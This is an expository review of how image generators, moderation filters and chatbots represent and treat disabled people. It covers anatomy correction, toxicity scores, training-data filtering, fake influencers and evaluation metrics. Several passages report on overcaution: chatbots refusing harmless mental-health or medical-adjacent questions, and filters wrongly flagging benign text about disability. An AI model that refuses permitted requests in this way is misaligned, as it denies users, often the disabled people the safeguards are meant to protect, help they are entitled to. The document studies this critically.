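Image generators have often drawn people with six fingers or a third arm, and developers have built tools to catch these errors. *HumanRefiner* (2024) describes one that works in several stages:

1. A scorer for abnormal bodies and a set of negative prompts steer the first version of the picture.
2. The system redraws the figure to fit a body pose.
3. A detector looks for limbs that are still abnormal.
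4. A second generator paints over each limb that the detector marks.

A tool like this pushes bodies toward the norm by design, because its developers defined departures from the standard body as errors to remove. If the detector counts a missing hand as abnormal, the last stage will add a hand to an image of an amputee. The reward models in the previous examples, by contrast, have to learn a preference for conventional bodies from raters.

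#### Telling an amputee from a mistake

The more often a generator omits hands by accident, the more likely a missing hand is to be a mistake. If, for example, 100 of every 100,000 pictures of people should show someone without a hand, and the generator leaves out a hand by accident in another 1,000, then 10 of every 11 missing hands are errors. A tool that always added the missing hand would be right 91% of the time, but it would also add one to every person who should be shown without it.

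Suppose a better generator makes only ten such errors. Ten of every 11 missing hands then belong to amputees, so the same tool is wrong 91% of the time. A correction that was defensible for the generators of 2022 can do more harm than good once generators improve.

The prompt is the most useful evidence of whether a missing hand is an error. If the user asked for a woman whose arm ends below the elbow, the image should not show a hand on that arm. When a user edits a photograph, the original shows what the body should look like. If neither is available, a system could look at how the limb ends. A healed residual limb has a definite shape, and the person may have a pinned sleeve or a prosthesis, while a drawing error is more likely to fade out or merge with the background. A detector could learn to tell them apart only from photographs of people with limb differences, labelled as correct.

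Some cases would remain uncertain, and people find them difficult too. The Microsoft-led researchers behind the community ratings manually removed images with "deformed bodies" before any community members saw them. An automatic tool could leave uncertain cases alone or ask the user.

#### Stock negative prompts

A negative prompt such as Freepik's, which lists "missing limbs", takes the place of the empty text in the guidance formula. This changes the approximate reading to

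$$p_s(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c) \left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid n)}\right)^{s-1}$$

where *n* is the negative prompt. The more typical a picture is of "missing limbs", the more weight it loses.

For example, if limb differences would appear in 0.2% of unguided pictures for "a woman in a café" and in 0.2% of pictures for the empty text, ordinary guidance leaves the share at 0.2%. If they appear in 20% of the pictures that fit the negative prompt, the share at *s* = 3 falls to about one in eight million. The formula is too rough for the exact number to mean much, but a user who pasted in the list to avoid extra fingers would probably never see an amputee again and would have no reason to notice.

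### Whether the data could explain everything

Even without preference training, image generators can stereotype disabled people as wheelchair users. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released before such training was common, and in INCLUDE-BENCH it favoured wheelchairs like every other model. Guidance could still contribute to the stereotype, because Lichtenberg and colleagues ran every model with its default settings, which for Stable Diffusion 1.5 include strong guidance.

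SDXL Turbo's results are harder to attribute mainly to guidance. The model normally runs without it, yet almost all its pictures in the 2024 audit showed wheelchairs. Its developers trained it partly to imitate SDXL, so it may have picked up some of the effects of guidance indirectly, but the result suggests that a model can default very strongly to wheelchairs even without guidance.

In INCLUDE-BENCH, the word "disabled" mostly produced wheelchair users, while "impaired" seldom did. This also points to the training data. The same models produced both sets with the same settings, so the difference must start with what the models learned about the two words. Guidance may then have enlarged it.

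Some newer models can draw bodies that older ones got wrong, as ChatGPT eventually did with Jess Smith's arm. This counts against the idea that preference training always normalises bodies, since OpenAI uses it widely. The improvement is compatible with the formula, because raters who care about the prompt will reward an accurate picture with one arm over a conventional picture with two. It does not show how often the same model draws a limb difference unprompted.

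The case for a normalising effect is stronger for some techniques than for others. Anatomy checks that treat every missing limb as an error would have this effect almost by definition, although it is unclear how many commercial systems use them. Experiments have shown that guidance amplifies skews in gender and race, and that some reward models favour attractive, thinner faces. Guidance and these reward models may also normalise depictions of disability, but this is a prediction rather than an experimental finding.

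The prediction about guidance would be easy to test. A researcher could use an open model to generate a few hundred pictures of "a disabled person" at guidance scales of 1, 2, 4 and 7.5, and count how many contain a wheelchair. If nearly all the pictures at a scale of 1 do, guidance is not the main cause. Comparing that share with the share in training pictures with similar captions would then show whether training had increased it.

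Reward models need a different test, because edited pictures introduce the distortions that Xu found. Real photographs could avoid those distortions. An amputee can pose with and without a prosthesis, and many wheelchair users can pose in both a wheelchair and an armchair, with the same face, clothes and light. If a reward model consistently scored the armchair portrait higher for the prompt "a photo of a person", the sitter's disability would be the most likely reason.

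## Safety filters, moderation and refusals

Commercial AI services usually combine the model with other programs, which may check the prompt before it reaches the model or the result before it reaches the user. Developers add these programs to stop sexual, violent or hateful material, but the programs could also block or change a harmless request about a disabled person.

### Where a deployed system can step in

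Imagine that a woman who has had a breast removed asks a chatbot to illustrate her blog with "a woman at a swimming pool with a mastectomy scar". Her request could fail at four points:

1. A word list or classifier screens the prompt. It might block the request because it treats scars as a sign of gore.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt before passing it to the image generator. It might produce "a confident woman in a swimsuit", with no scar.
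3. The chatbot itself refuses. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and a chatbot might extend what it learned about sexual images to this one.
4. A classifier checks the finished picture. It might mistake a bare, scarred chest for nudity or injury and withhold the image.

Users can see a refusal, but a system can rewrite a prompt without their knowledge. A user whose request for scars is rewritten may conclude that the generator can't draw them. Auditors also have difficulty identifying the cause, as they did when Sora failed to show fat runners.

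*FlowGuard* (2026) describes a detector that checks images for unsafe content while they are still being generated. One of the "unsafe" prompts in its dataset asks for a muscular man with scars and burns. The label is reasonable because the prompt also asks for "horror" and "morbid". But a classifier trained on such examples could learn to treat scars as unsafe, unless it also sees harmless prompts about scarred people.

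Prompt rewriting can be intended to reduce bias. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that the company applied "at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" specified no race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. But varying race and gender does not increase the share of firefighters shown as disabled. If a rewriter simply added "disabled" to some prompts, most current generators would produce pictures of people in wheelchairs.

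### Toxicity scores before chatbots

Most of the evidence concerns text, and the oldest comes from tools for moderating online comments. Perspective, made by Google's Jigsaw unit, gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, published its scores for some harmless sentences:

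| Sentence | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| I am a tall person. | 0.03 |
| I am a person. | 0.08 |
| I am a blind person. | 0.39 |
| I am a deaf person. | 0.44 |
| I am a person with mental illness. | 0.62 |

The effect of a high score depends on what a website does with it. A forum that hid everything above 0.5 would hide the last sentence. A forum that sent high-scoring comments to a human moderator would publish it late. A third might ask the writer to reconsider the wording, implying that their description of themselves was rude.

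These short sentences exaggerate the problem. Hutchinson and colleagues also took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with phrases such as "a deaf person". Phrases that disability organisations recommend raised the score by only 0.007 on average, and phrases they advise against raised it by 0.057. The effect is presumably smaller because most of an ordinary sentence is about something else.

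The likely cause is that these words often appear in toxic comments and alongside negative topics in the training data. In a Jigsaw dataset of comments, annotators labelled 21% of those mentioning mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Comments about mental illness also mentioned guns, homelessness and drugs unusually often. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat "mental illness" as a sign of toxicity without learning what makes a comment abusive.

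Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, tested four sentiment tools and two versions of a toxicity classifier with templates such as "I have a ... friend". Words like "deaf", "blind" and "autistic" raised toxicity scores by 0.06 in the original classifier and by 0.10 in the version meant to be unbiased. The group also included "mentally handicapped", which many people find offensive, so part of the increase may be defensible. Clinical terms such as "hearing loss" hardly affected toxicity scores but lowered VADER's sentiment score by 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. Later researchers used VADER to judge what chatbots write about disabled people, so some of the negativity they measured probably came from the tool.

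### Filters for AI-generated text

Comment moderators can leave doubtful cases to a person, but a chatbot's output needs an immediate decision. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested whether automatic filters wrongly flag text about some groups more than other text. For a group *i*, they define suppression as

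$$\text{suppression}_i = \frac{\text{share of harmless texts about } i \text{ that the filter flags}}{\text{share of all harmless texts that the filter flags}}$$

A value of 1 means the group fares no worse than average. For tools that return a score instead of a yes or no, the same comparison uses median scores.

They used three kinds of text. The first was a large set of online comments and tweets. The second, meant to resemble the stories people write with AI, consisted mostly of plot summaries of films and television episodes, along with some test material from OpenAI. A summary counted as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds. The third, a subset of the first, contained template phrases that differ only in the group they name. These are the results for disability:

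| Filter | Comments and tweets | Plot summaries and similar | Template phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (flags) | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.00 |
| Anthropic (flags) | 0.92 | 1.28 | 0.89 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Google (scores) | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.65 |
| Perspective (scores) | 1.16 | 0.97 | 2.92 |

The paper concludes that filters suppress text about most identity groups, but its results for disability are mixed. OpenAI's filter was nearly three times as likely to flag a harmless plot summary if it concerned disability, while Llama Guard was about half as likely. In comments and tweets, all three filters that return flags treated disability slightly better than average.

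Ratios can also mislead, because the filters differ in how much they flag overall. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged about 3% of all harmless texts in the second set, and 2.88 times that is roughly 9%. Anthropic's wrongly flagged about 8%, and 1.28 times that is roughly 10%. A writer whose story involves a disabled character would have had about as many false alarms from either filter.

As Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge, the plot summaries can't show that mentioning disability caused the flags, since films about disability may contain more or less violence or despair than other films. The template phrases avoid this problem, and OpenAI's filter made no mistakes on those about disability. OpenAI had trained it on similar templates, which suggests that developers can largely stop a filter from flagging text just because it contains a particular word. Perspective still gave the disability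 templates a median score almost three times the normal one, four years after Hutchinson and colleagues described the fault.

Where filters reported a reason, they were more likely to flag text for self-harm if it was related to disability. That could affect a story about someone adjusting to a spinal injury or a frank account of depression. Google's tool also gave disability-related text high scores for "Health", but this is a weaker sign of prejudice because the tool also has categories for topics such as finance and religion, and text about disability is often about health.

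Proebsting and colleagues collected the plot summaries in the summer of 2024, and there appears to be no later retest of the disability figures. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues reported a larger audit of five moderation services, but they also ran their queries in 2024. The services again differed widely. On one dataset of mostly machine-written text, OpenAI's service scored 93% and Google's 41% at ranking hateful texts about disabled people above harmless ones. Guessing would score 50%.

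### Insults that filters miss

Hartmann and colleagues also found that most services missed much of the hate aimed at disabled people, especially when it contained no slur. The same tools can therefore block harmless remarks about disability while letting hurtful ones through.

*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compares software's toxicity ratings with those of disabled people, who rated ableist comments 7.1 out of 10 on average. The Perspective, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI classifiers rated the same comments between 3.3 and 4.0 on average. Language models came closer, but they too underrated the toxicity of insults phrased as compliments. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average of 9.7, while GPT-4 gave it 3.8.

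Some language models made the opposite mistake, rating a comment as more ableist than disabled people did. The comment, written in capital letters, said that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still affects them. Disabled raters scored its ableism at 1.3, while Claude scored it at 6.6 and Llama at 6.0. A filter built on the models' scores could remove this objection to a slur while keeping the remark about autism.

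Both errors could come from relying on words more than meaning, since the comment about dwarfism contains a slur and the one about autism contains only pleasant words. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland et al., 2025) tested how well four language models identify ableism towards autistic people. It found that the models tended to match keywords, whereas human annotators considered the context, the speaker and the likely effect.

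Harmful advice is even harder for a toxicity filter to catch. In *DisaBench*, Kim and colleagues describe a chatbot telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. The advice contains no toxic language, so a filter would have to take into account that the user is blind and that the pan will burn them.

### Refusals

Developers use examples to teach chatbots when to refuse, so a chatbot can refuse too often or too rarely. *DisaBench* includes a request for reasons why people with visual impairments should not vote. Annotators labelled responses to it harmful, and refusing the request or correcting its premise would have been better.

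Other refusals harm the person asking. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports on interviews with mental-health professionals and people who use chatbots for mental-health support. When one user talked about how alcohol affects people as they age, the chatbot treated this as a request for medical advice. Another user asked about something important to her identity and called the chatbot's offer to discuss fiction instead "insulting". Participants wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. Interviews can't establish how often such refusals happen.

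### Filters on training images

Safety filters can affect image generators before anyone writes a prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company removed violent and sexual images from the model's training data (2022). OpenAI accepted many false positives so that its classifiers would catch nearly everything harmful. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

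Filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. A test model trained on the unfiltered data drew more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", and one trained on the filtered data drew almost only men. To explain the imbalance, OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may themselves have been biased.

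To correct this, OpenAI trained another classifier to predict whether a picture came from the original or the filtered collection. OpenAI then gave more weight in training to pictures that resembled the missing ones. This reduced the changes for "man" and "woman" to about 1% in either direction.

OpenAI published no such figures for disability. A violence filter could plausibly mistake a residual limb or a burn scar for a fresh injury. Reweighting would only partly make up for the loss of these pictures. If a filter removed 95% of the pictures of amputees and 5% of all others, each remaining picture of an amputee would have to count 19 times as much as other pictures to restore the balance, and the model would learn repeatedly from the same few people. If the filter removed every picture of an amputee, reweighting could not help.

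OpenAI relaxed the training filters for its next model. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* says that this enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women, and lists ChatGPT's refusals among the system's other safeguards. Relying more on checks after training may help disabled people in the same way, since a model can learn what a scar looks like even if those checks wrongly block some pictures of scars.

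### Blocked prompts and unnoticed harm in pictures

There are scattered reports of generators blocking images, such as Imagen 3 refusing to show a sign language interpreter. However, there appears to be no published test of how often image or video generators refuse prompts about amputees, scars or disabled people.

Two studies designed for other purposes suggest that ordinary prompts usually pass safety filters. INCLUDE-BENCH contains a full set of pictures for every prompt, including those from Google's and OpenAI's commercial models. Either those services accepted every prompt with words such as "disabled" and "blind", or the researchers repeated any that failed. *Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026) also reports a full set of pictures from GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4 Ultra for 800 prompts about blind people and people with dwarfism. But both sets of prompts mostly describe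 everyday scenes, and filters are more likely to block scars, amputations or bare skin.

A proper test for disability could borrow its design from *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for excessive refusals by image generators. It pairs safe and unsafe prompts on the same subject, such as a design about overcoming the desire to self-harm and a picture of someone cutting themselves. A disability pair might consist of a safe prompt for a swimmer with a healed residual limb and an unsafe prompt for a graphic scene of an accident. Developers could publish the refusal rates in their system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards.

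The evidence that image filters miss harm is much better. Xu and colleagues ran two safety detectors, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, on 2,400 generated pictures, and both rated every picture safe. Five disability experts, using guidelines that two advocacy organisations had helped refine, judged 32.2% of the pictures of blind people and 37.5% of those of people with dwarfism to be harmful. The faults included mechanical-looking eyes, misused canes, adults who looked like children, and people with dwarfism shown as fantasy characters.

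Developers built the detectors to find categories such as violence and sexual content, so missing these harms was not exactly a malfunction. Some of the harms can be recognized only by comparing the picture with the prompt. Under the guidelines, for example, a picture of a man of average height is harmful only if someone asked for a man with dwarfism. A company that reports that its pictures passed a safety check has not checked for these harms. The detectors were still unreliable when given the new guidelines.

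The gap probably extends beyond disability. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compares safety classifiers with a diverse group of human raters and finds that all the classifiers missed many of the bias problems the raters noticed. Of the 88 cases that every classifier flagged as unsafe, only 16 concerned bias.

### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to filter, including protecting disabled people and others with non-normative bodies. People have used image and video tools to mock fat people and to erase facial scars, and older generators produced sexualised images of trans people when users hadn't asked for them. Without filters there would be more of this, and the people pictured would be harmed. Proebsting and colleagues, whose paper is about excessive filtering, accept that companies can have legitimate reasons to err on the side of caution, since generative systems have contributed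 to serious harm, including suicide.

Because abuse is rare compared with ordinary use, a filter that catches most abuse can still block more harmless requests than abusive ones. If 1% of requests mentioning disability are abusive, and a filter catches 90% of those but also blocks 9% of the harmless ones, then out of 10,000 requests it stops 90 abusive ones and 891 harmless ones. Ten needless refusals may be justified to prevent one sexualised picture of a real person, but hardly to prevent one rude joke. Disabled people are also likely to make many of the harmless requests, so the filter would often refuse the people it is meant to protect.

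*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) recommends adjusting a classifier's threshold to balance the two kinds of error. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more abuse through. A better classifier can reduce both errors. On one set of online comments, Hartmann and colleagues found that Google's service wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless comments and missed 2% of the toxic ones, while Amazon's had error rates of about 8% for both.

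## What good representation would be

Before anyone can count a generator's mistakes, they have to decide what a good picture of a disabled person is. Critics of generated images use at least four standards and often mix them:

- A set of pictures is statistically accurate if the people in it resemble the real population of disabled people in age, type of disability, work, mood and so on.
- A picture is positive if the person looks happy, capable or admirable.
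- It is unremarkable if disability is an ordinary part of an ordinary scene.
- It is chosen if the person shown decided how to appear.

Ruth, an imaginary wheelchair user, has moved to a town where the pub and the community centre both have steps. She illustrates a blog post about her loneliness with an AI-generated picture of herself alone at a window on a Saturday night. She chose the picture and it accurately reflects her life, but it fails the standards of being positive and unremarkable. An editor could meet both standards by replacing it with a picture of Ruth laughing among friends, but that picture would misrepresent her life.

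An accurate set would include people who are in pain or out of work, in proportion to their numbers. A set of only scenes like Ruth's would be inaccurate, as would a set of only cheerful office workers, even if they looked ordinary.

According to Mack and colleagues, earlier research found that disabled people want to see average portrayals of disabled life, neither tragic nor inspiring. That is a good reason to make unremarkable pictures the default, but Ruth can still decide for herself what to post because the picture is of her. Most generated pictures show nobody in particular, so the person who writes the prompt decides instead.

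### What people choose for a presentation

Mack and colleagues ran an online experiment with 103 US adults, 35 of them disabled, to test whether users can learn to avoid stereotypes. Participants imagined that their school or workplace had no good stock photo library and had asked them to generate pictures for a presentation about people with disabilities. Each participant saw ten DALL·E 3 pictures, two from each of the four groups of stereotypes and two with no stereotype. They rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to use each picture and how well it represented the person.

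They then rated the same pictures again. Some first read a one-page illustrated lesson on the four groups. Others saw, under each picture, a language model's verdict on whether it contained a stereotype. Some had both, and a control group had neither.

The lesson made people less willing to use stereotyped pictures. The average rating for likelihood of use fell from 3.8 to 3.2 among those who had only the lesson, and from 4.2 to 3.6 among those who also had the AI feedback. Ratings of how well the pictures represented disability also fell, but not significantly (p = 0.06), so the lesson may have affected both judgements. Ratings of the pictures without stereotypes hardly changed, which suggests that people had not simply become wary of all the pictures.

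A drop of 0.6 on a seven-point scale is modest, and real behaviour might change less. Participants gave their second ratings soon after reading what was wrong with such pictures, and their answers didn't affect a real presentation. Reactions varied widely. Two disabled participants lowered their rating of a picture of a blind person in a blindfold from 7 to 1, while others noticed a stereotype and took off only one point. The lesson also made people less confident in their judgement, perhaps because they had just learned how much they could miss.

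The AI feedback had no significant effect, possibly because of its errors. It reported no stereotype in 17 of the 40 stereotyped pictures. The model's answers about whether a picture belonged to a given group matched the researchers' about 80% of the time. But a program that never reported anything could have matched them up to 80% of the time, because each group accounted for at least ten of the study's 50 pictures. When the feedback was wrong, participants still changed their ratings to match it in about half of the cases.

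Recognising a stereotype is also easier than getting rid of one. Mack and colleagues watched ten people generate 119 pictures with DALL·E 3, with both kinds of help available. One wanted a picture of a blind woman pouring milk with a finger inside the glass to feel when it was full, a technique she had learned from a blind client. After five pictures without the finger, she began to doubt what she knew and said "maybe it's not a thing."

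Another participant asked for "a person with one arm", got people in casts and slings, and switched to "a person with a prosthetic arm". The new prompt avoided the fault only by changing the person, and it would not have helped Jess Smith, who hadn't asked for a prosthesis. A third tried to replace a blind person's wheeled walker with a white cane, but called the cane a "walking stick". Users who don't know the name of a device will struggle to prompt for it.

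### Signs that viewers recognise

Many participants in the experiment applied a simpler test than any of the four standards and asked whether the person "looked" disabled. One wrote that "the wheel chair was all I needed to make my decision". The lowest-rated of the pictures without stereotypes showed someone with bipolar disorder in a grocery shop, and the main complaint was that the person didn't look disabled enough. Some participants wanted visible suffering, such as a seizure in a picture of epilepsy. One interviewee thought a picture of a disabled man using a computer was unrealistic because nobody was helping him.

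Some disabled people also favoured pictures that had been classed as pitying, so ignorance among non-disabled people doesn't explain all of this. An interviewee with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) rejected a peaceful picture and kept generating until she got one that showed the anger she knows, but the AI feedback flagged that picture for pity. A disabled participant liked a picture of a tired woman at a post office, which the researchers had classed as pitying, because chronic fatigue can make such errands feel impossible. Disabled participants tended to rate stereotyped pictures lower than non-disabled participants did, but the sample was too small for a statistical comparison.

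Better drawing would not resolve these disagreements, because a picture without words can tell viewers that someone is disabled only through a sign they already know, and the best-known signs are often stereotypes. The wheelchair is both a well-known sign and a stereotype because it is so distinctive of disabled people. It is a sensible choice for a single poster, but if thousands of people make the same choice, their posters will show almost no other kind of disabled person.

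Less familiar signs would add variety, but viewers may misread them. The finger in the glass is accurate, but many sighted viewers would mistake it for bad manners. When DALL·E 3 drew a deaf person reading braille, some participants thought the braille was an error, although some people are both deaf and blind. Participants disagreed about a picture of dyslexia in which letters swirl around a reader. One thought it captured the experience well, and another objected that it reduced dyslexia to "letters jumping around".

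A caption under an ordinary portrait can tell viewers about a person's condition without changing how the person is shown. DALL·E 3 sometimes put a book about the condition in the person's hands, which is a clumsy way to give the same information. Captions are less useful on a poster that people pass in two seconds, and they tend to get lost when someone copies the picture.

### Choosing whether to disclose

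Disabled people don't always want others to recognise their disability. Avatars, the figures that represent users in virtual reality, are a useful comparison because users design their own. In *It's Just Part of Me* (2022), most of the disabled people interviewed were willing to disclose their disabilities through an avatar, but three were not. One of the three, who is blind and has a prosthetic leg, felt that disability "really shouldn't matter" in a virtual world.

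Gualano, Jiang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with invisible disabilities, such as dyslexia and chronic illness, for *I Try to Represent Myself as I Am*. The paper describes three patterns: some participants are activists, some don't disclose their disabilities, and some decide according to the situation. It also distinguishes public signs of disability from private ones. A zebra-print shirt for Rare Disease Month is public because it is meant to inform others. One man with bipolar disorder wanted his avatar to wear knee and elbow pads, as protection for when his moods make him fall. The pads are a private sign because they represent his disability to him, while other users would see only sports gear.

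A public sign of disability can also backfire. *Inclusive Avatar Guidelines for People with Disabilities* (Zhang, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier diary study in which other users took avatars with such signs for jokes, which led to harassment. The paper's guidelines for developers draw on interviews with 60 disabled people and on earlier research. About half of the interviewees preferred human avatars, often so that others would see them as whole people. Eleven preferred robots, animals or other non-human figures, partly to escape the judgement they meet in real life. Nine wanted their avatar to reproduce movements such as a limp, while eight worried that such movements would reinforce stigma.

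Most of the guidelines give users more options, but one limits them. Eight interviewees wanted only equipment that shows independence, and one complained that films and games always use hospital wheelchairs, which are built for somebody else to push. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise developers to leave out devices that disabled people can't operate alone. But some disabled people need a companion to push them, and this rule would exclude them for the sake of a more positive image.

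When a picture represents a real person, these preferences are a strong reason to let that person decide how they are shown. For pictures that don't represent a real person, Mack and colleagues recommend neutral to positive expressions unless the prompt specifies otherwise. This default is reasonable for a single picture, but not for every picture in a set.

### Whether better pictures help disabled people

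Much of the research on generated images assumes that improving them would benefit disabled people. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Pictures in the media shape how people see disabled people.
2. Generated pictures make up a growing share of the media.
3. If generators could make better pictures of disabled people, users would publish them.
4. Better pictures would improve attitudes, and better attitudes would improve disabled people's lives.
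5. The gains would outweigh any harm that better generators do.
6. So better generators would benefit disabled people.

Thieme and colleagues state the first premise strongly, writing that media portrayals "profoundly influence societal perceptions". They assume this rather than test it, but it is plausible, and the second premise is hardly in doubt. Mack and colleagues' results weaken the third. A user who wants a wheelchair to show that someone is disabled will probably keep choosing wheelchairs, even if the generator offers alternatives.

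Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, question the last two premises. They write about marginalised groups in general, using the invented case of Thuy, a Vietnamese activist whom a technology company pays once to label photographs of Vietnamese artefacts. Her work improves the company's image generator. The company then puts the generator behind a paywall, so her community has to pay for an improvement that depended on her. Some people in her community couldn't use the generator even without the paywall, because they lack a reliable internet connection or the interface is inaccessible to them.

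Thuy's community could still benefit from pictures other people make. But Dalal and colleagues cite media scholars who argue that visibility alone doesn't change a group's material circumstances. A textbook publisher that can generate accurate pictures of Vietnamese culture may also stop consulting and paying Vietnamese people.

The same thing could happen to disabled people. A company could buy photographs of white canes from an organisation of blind people, then sell a service that doesn't work with a screen reader. An advertiser who wants to show a limb difference has to hire a model and a photographer until generators can draw one correctly, so improving the generators would directly reduce this work. Nobody seems to have measured how much work disabled models and photographers have lost. Some generated pictures will not replace any paid work, because the user could not have afforded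 a photograph.

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their case is speculative, and they support involving communities in AI development. Their argument doesn't settle whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but it does show that a better model may do little for the people who helped improve it unless they also get continuing pay, a share of ownership or at least access.

Good representation also benefits disabled people more directly, regardless of public attitudes, because they use image generators themselves. Jess Smith, for example, benefited when ChatGPT could finally draw her arm.

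### Fake influencers with Down syndrome

Dalal and colleagues also warn that better pictures of a group make its members easier to impersonate. In spring 2025, 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* described a network of Instagram accounts that stole videos from creators and altered the faces so the people seemed to have Down syndrome. The accounts directed viewers to sites that sell sexual content. Other accounts featured AI-generated women with amputated limbs.

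CBS News' *Why people are using AI to fake disabilities like Down syndrome online* identified more than 30 accounts that impersonated people with Down syndrome on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Only a few disclosed that they used AI. One had more than 130,000 followers, and its owner told CBS News, "I make good money from it." Alex Bolden, who has Down syndrome and works for the National Down Syndrome Society, spent years building a following of 24,000. The platforms removed the accounts CBS News flagged, but many others remained.

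A year later, AI-generated characters with Down syndrome were selling resin lamps, crochet handbags and clay bowls in videos that AFP's *AI-generated videos use Down syndrome to make sales* (2026) examined. The characters say that people bully them for selling these crafts. Nathan Rowe of Down Syndrome International told AFP that the videos crowd out real entrepreneurs with Down syndrome and encourage people to think that someone with Down syndrome couldn't have made such things and that "it must be AI". His account of lost income is more concrete than Thuy's, but he was describing a possible loss, and AFP gives no figures.

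Some of the fakes are also inaccurate. AFP's *AI used to make 'fetishised' images of disabled women* describes a model whose vitiligo, a condition that causes white patches on the skin, makes her exactly half white and half brown. Higgsfield, a platform for creating virtual models, lets users add vitiligo, albinism, burns and scars. A woman with a burn scar could use the same options to make an accurate picture of herself, so whether these options do good depends on who uses them and for what.

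Other fakes would pass most tests of appearance. One of the accounts CBS News found used the caption "Be proud of yourself and your differences!", which is positive, and a young woman dancing to a popular song is unremarkable. The objection is that nobody with Down syndrome chose this portrayal, and an auditor can't learn that from the picture.

Better generators will probably make such accounts more convincing. Blocking prompts about Down syndrome would be a poor remedy, because it would keep people with Down syndrome out of honest pictures and do little to stop face-swapped videos. Platforms can act against the deception itself, but so far they have often waited for a journalist or a charity to complain.

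### Videos that disabled people made themselves

In *Creating Disability Story Videos with Generative AI*, Niu, Clements and Kim (2026) worked with nine members of a disability advocacy group, whose disabilities included autism, cerebral palsy and visual impairment. Each member made a roughly one-minute video from a ChatGPT script, six DALL·E pictures and a synthetic voice. The participants decided on the story and the prompts, and a researcher operated the software.

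Many of the stories are about barriers. A man with a walker can't enter a restaurant because of its stairs, and a wheelchair user can't board a train in Boston because the ramp is too steep. These are almost textbook examples of the social model, and like Ruth's picture they would fail a test for positive portrayals. A generator that always showed disabled people as happy and included would be useless for telling these stories. Even the generator the participants used made it difficult, as one of them couldn't get a picture of someone unable to climb the stairs.

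Seven of the nine people told their story through an invented character. A visually impaired man said his character goes through what he has gone through, and is also "the guy I want to be". Niu and colleagues see this as a new form of disclosure, in which people share real experiences through a made-up identity. It could protect them from harassment when they describe their lives online.

The fake influencers are invented characters too, but the nine participants drew on their own experience, while the people behind the fake accounts copy or invent someone else's to make money. A label saying a video is AI-generated would apply to both. Niu and colleagues therefore ask platforms that restrict AI-generated videos to avoid suppressing the ones disabled people make about their own lives.

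The tools also produced familiar stereotypes. ChatGPT put a character with cerebral palsy in a wheelchair, though the participant hadn't asked for one, and gave a blind character dark glasses. It drew a standard walker instead of a posterior walker, whose frame is behind the user. Correcting such errors took several attempts and didn't always succeed. Participants worried about losing control of the story, and one complained that using AI meant "asking the computer to do the thinking for you."

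Seven participants were nevertheless positive about sharing their videos on social media. The participants were a small group who already campaign on disability, and they had help with the software, so others might be less keen or find the tools harder to use. The two who had doubts thought that the video wasn't good enough or that posting it would change nothing. One of them would still show his to people who run public buildings, hoping to start a conversation about access.

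## What automatic scores reward and miss

A developer comparing two versions of an image generator may have hundreds of thousands of pictures to assess, too many for a panel of disabled people to review. Developers therefore use software that scores individual pictures or whole sets. If the software scores stereotypes higher than accurate pictures, choosing the version with the better score will make the generator worse.

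### What each score compares

CLIPScore measures how close a picture's CLIP embedding is to its prompt's. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) groups it with PickScore, HPS and ImageReward as an embedding-based metric. Other metrics rely on a model's answers to questions about the picture. VQAScore, for example, uses the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. According to AIhub's *VQAScore* (2024), it matches human judgements better than CLIPScore does on several general benchmarks. Developers can also use a model as judge, which means giving a multimodal language model a list of criteria, called a rubric, and having it mark each picture.

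FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) ignores the prompt and compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers. The software then calculates the average μ and the spread Σ of those lists for the real set *r* and the generated set *g*:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

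A lower FID is better, and the score is zero when the generated pictures and the reference set have identical averages and spreads. A good FID means the generated pictures resemble the reference set, whatever that set contains.

Suppose the network records only one feature, which is 1 if a picture shows a wheelchair and 0 if it doesn't. The reference set is stock photographs of disabled people, 95% of them with wheelchairs. A generator that also shows wheelchairs 95% of the time gets a perfect score of 0. One that shows them 10% of the time, which is closer to real life, gets a worse score of 0.73.

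FID is also poor at detecting when a generator leaves disabled people out. If it measured only whether a person has a visible disability, and 4% of the people in the reference set had one, a generator that left all of them out would score 0.04. A real FID combines about 2,000 features, so a slight improvement in lighting or sharpness could easily hide that difference.

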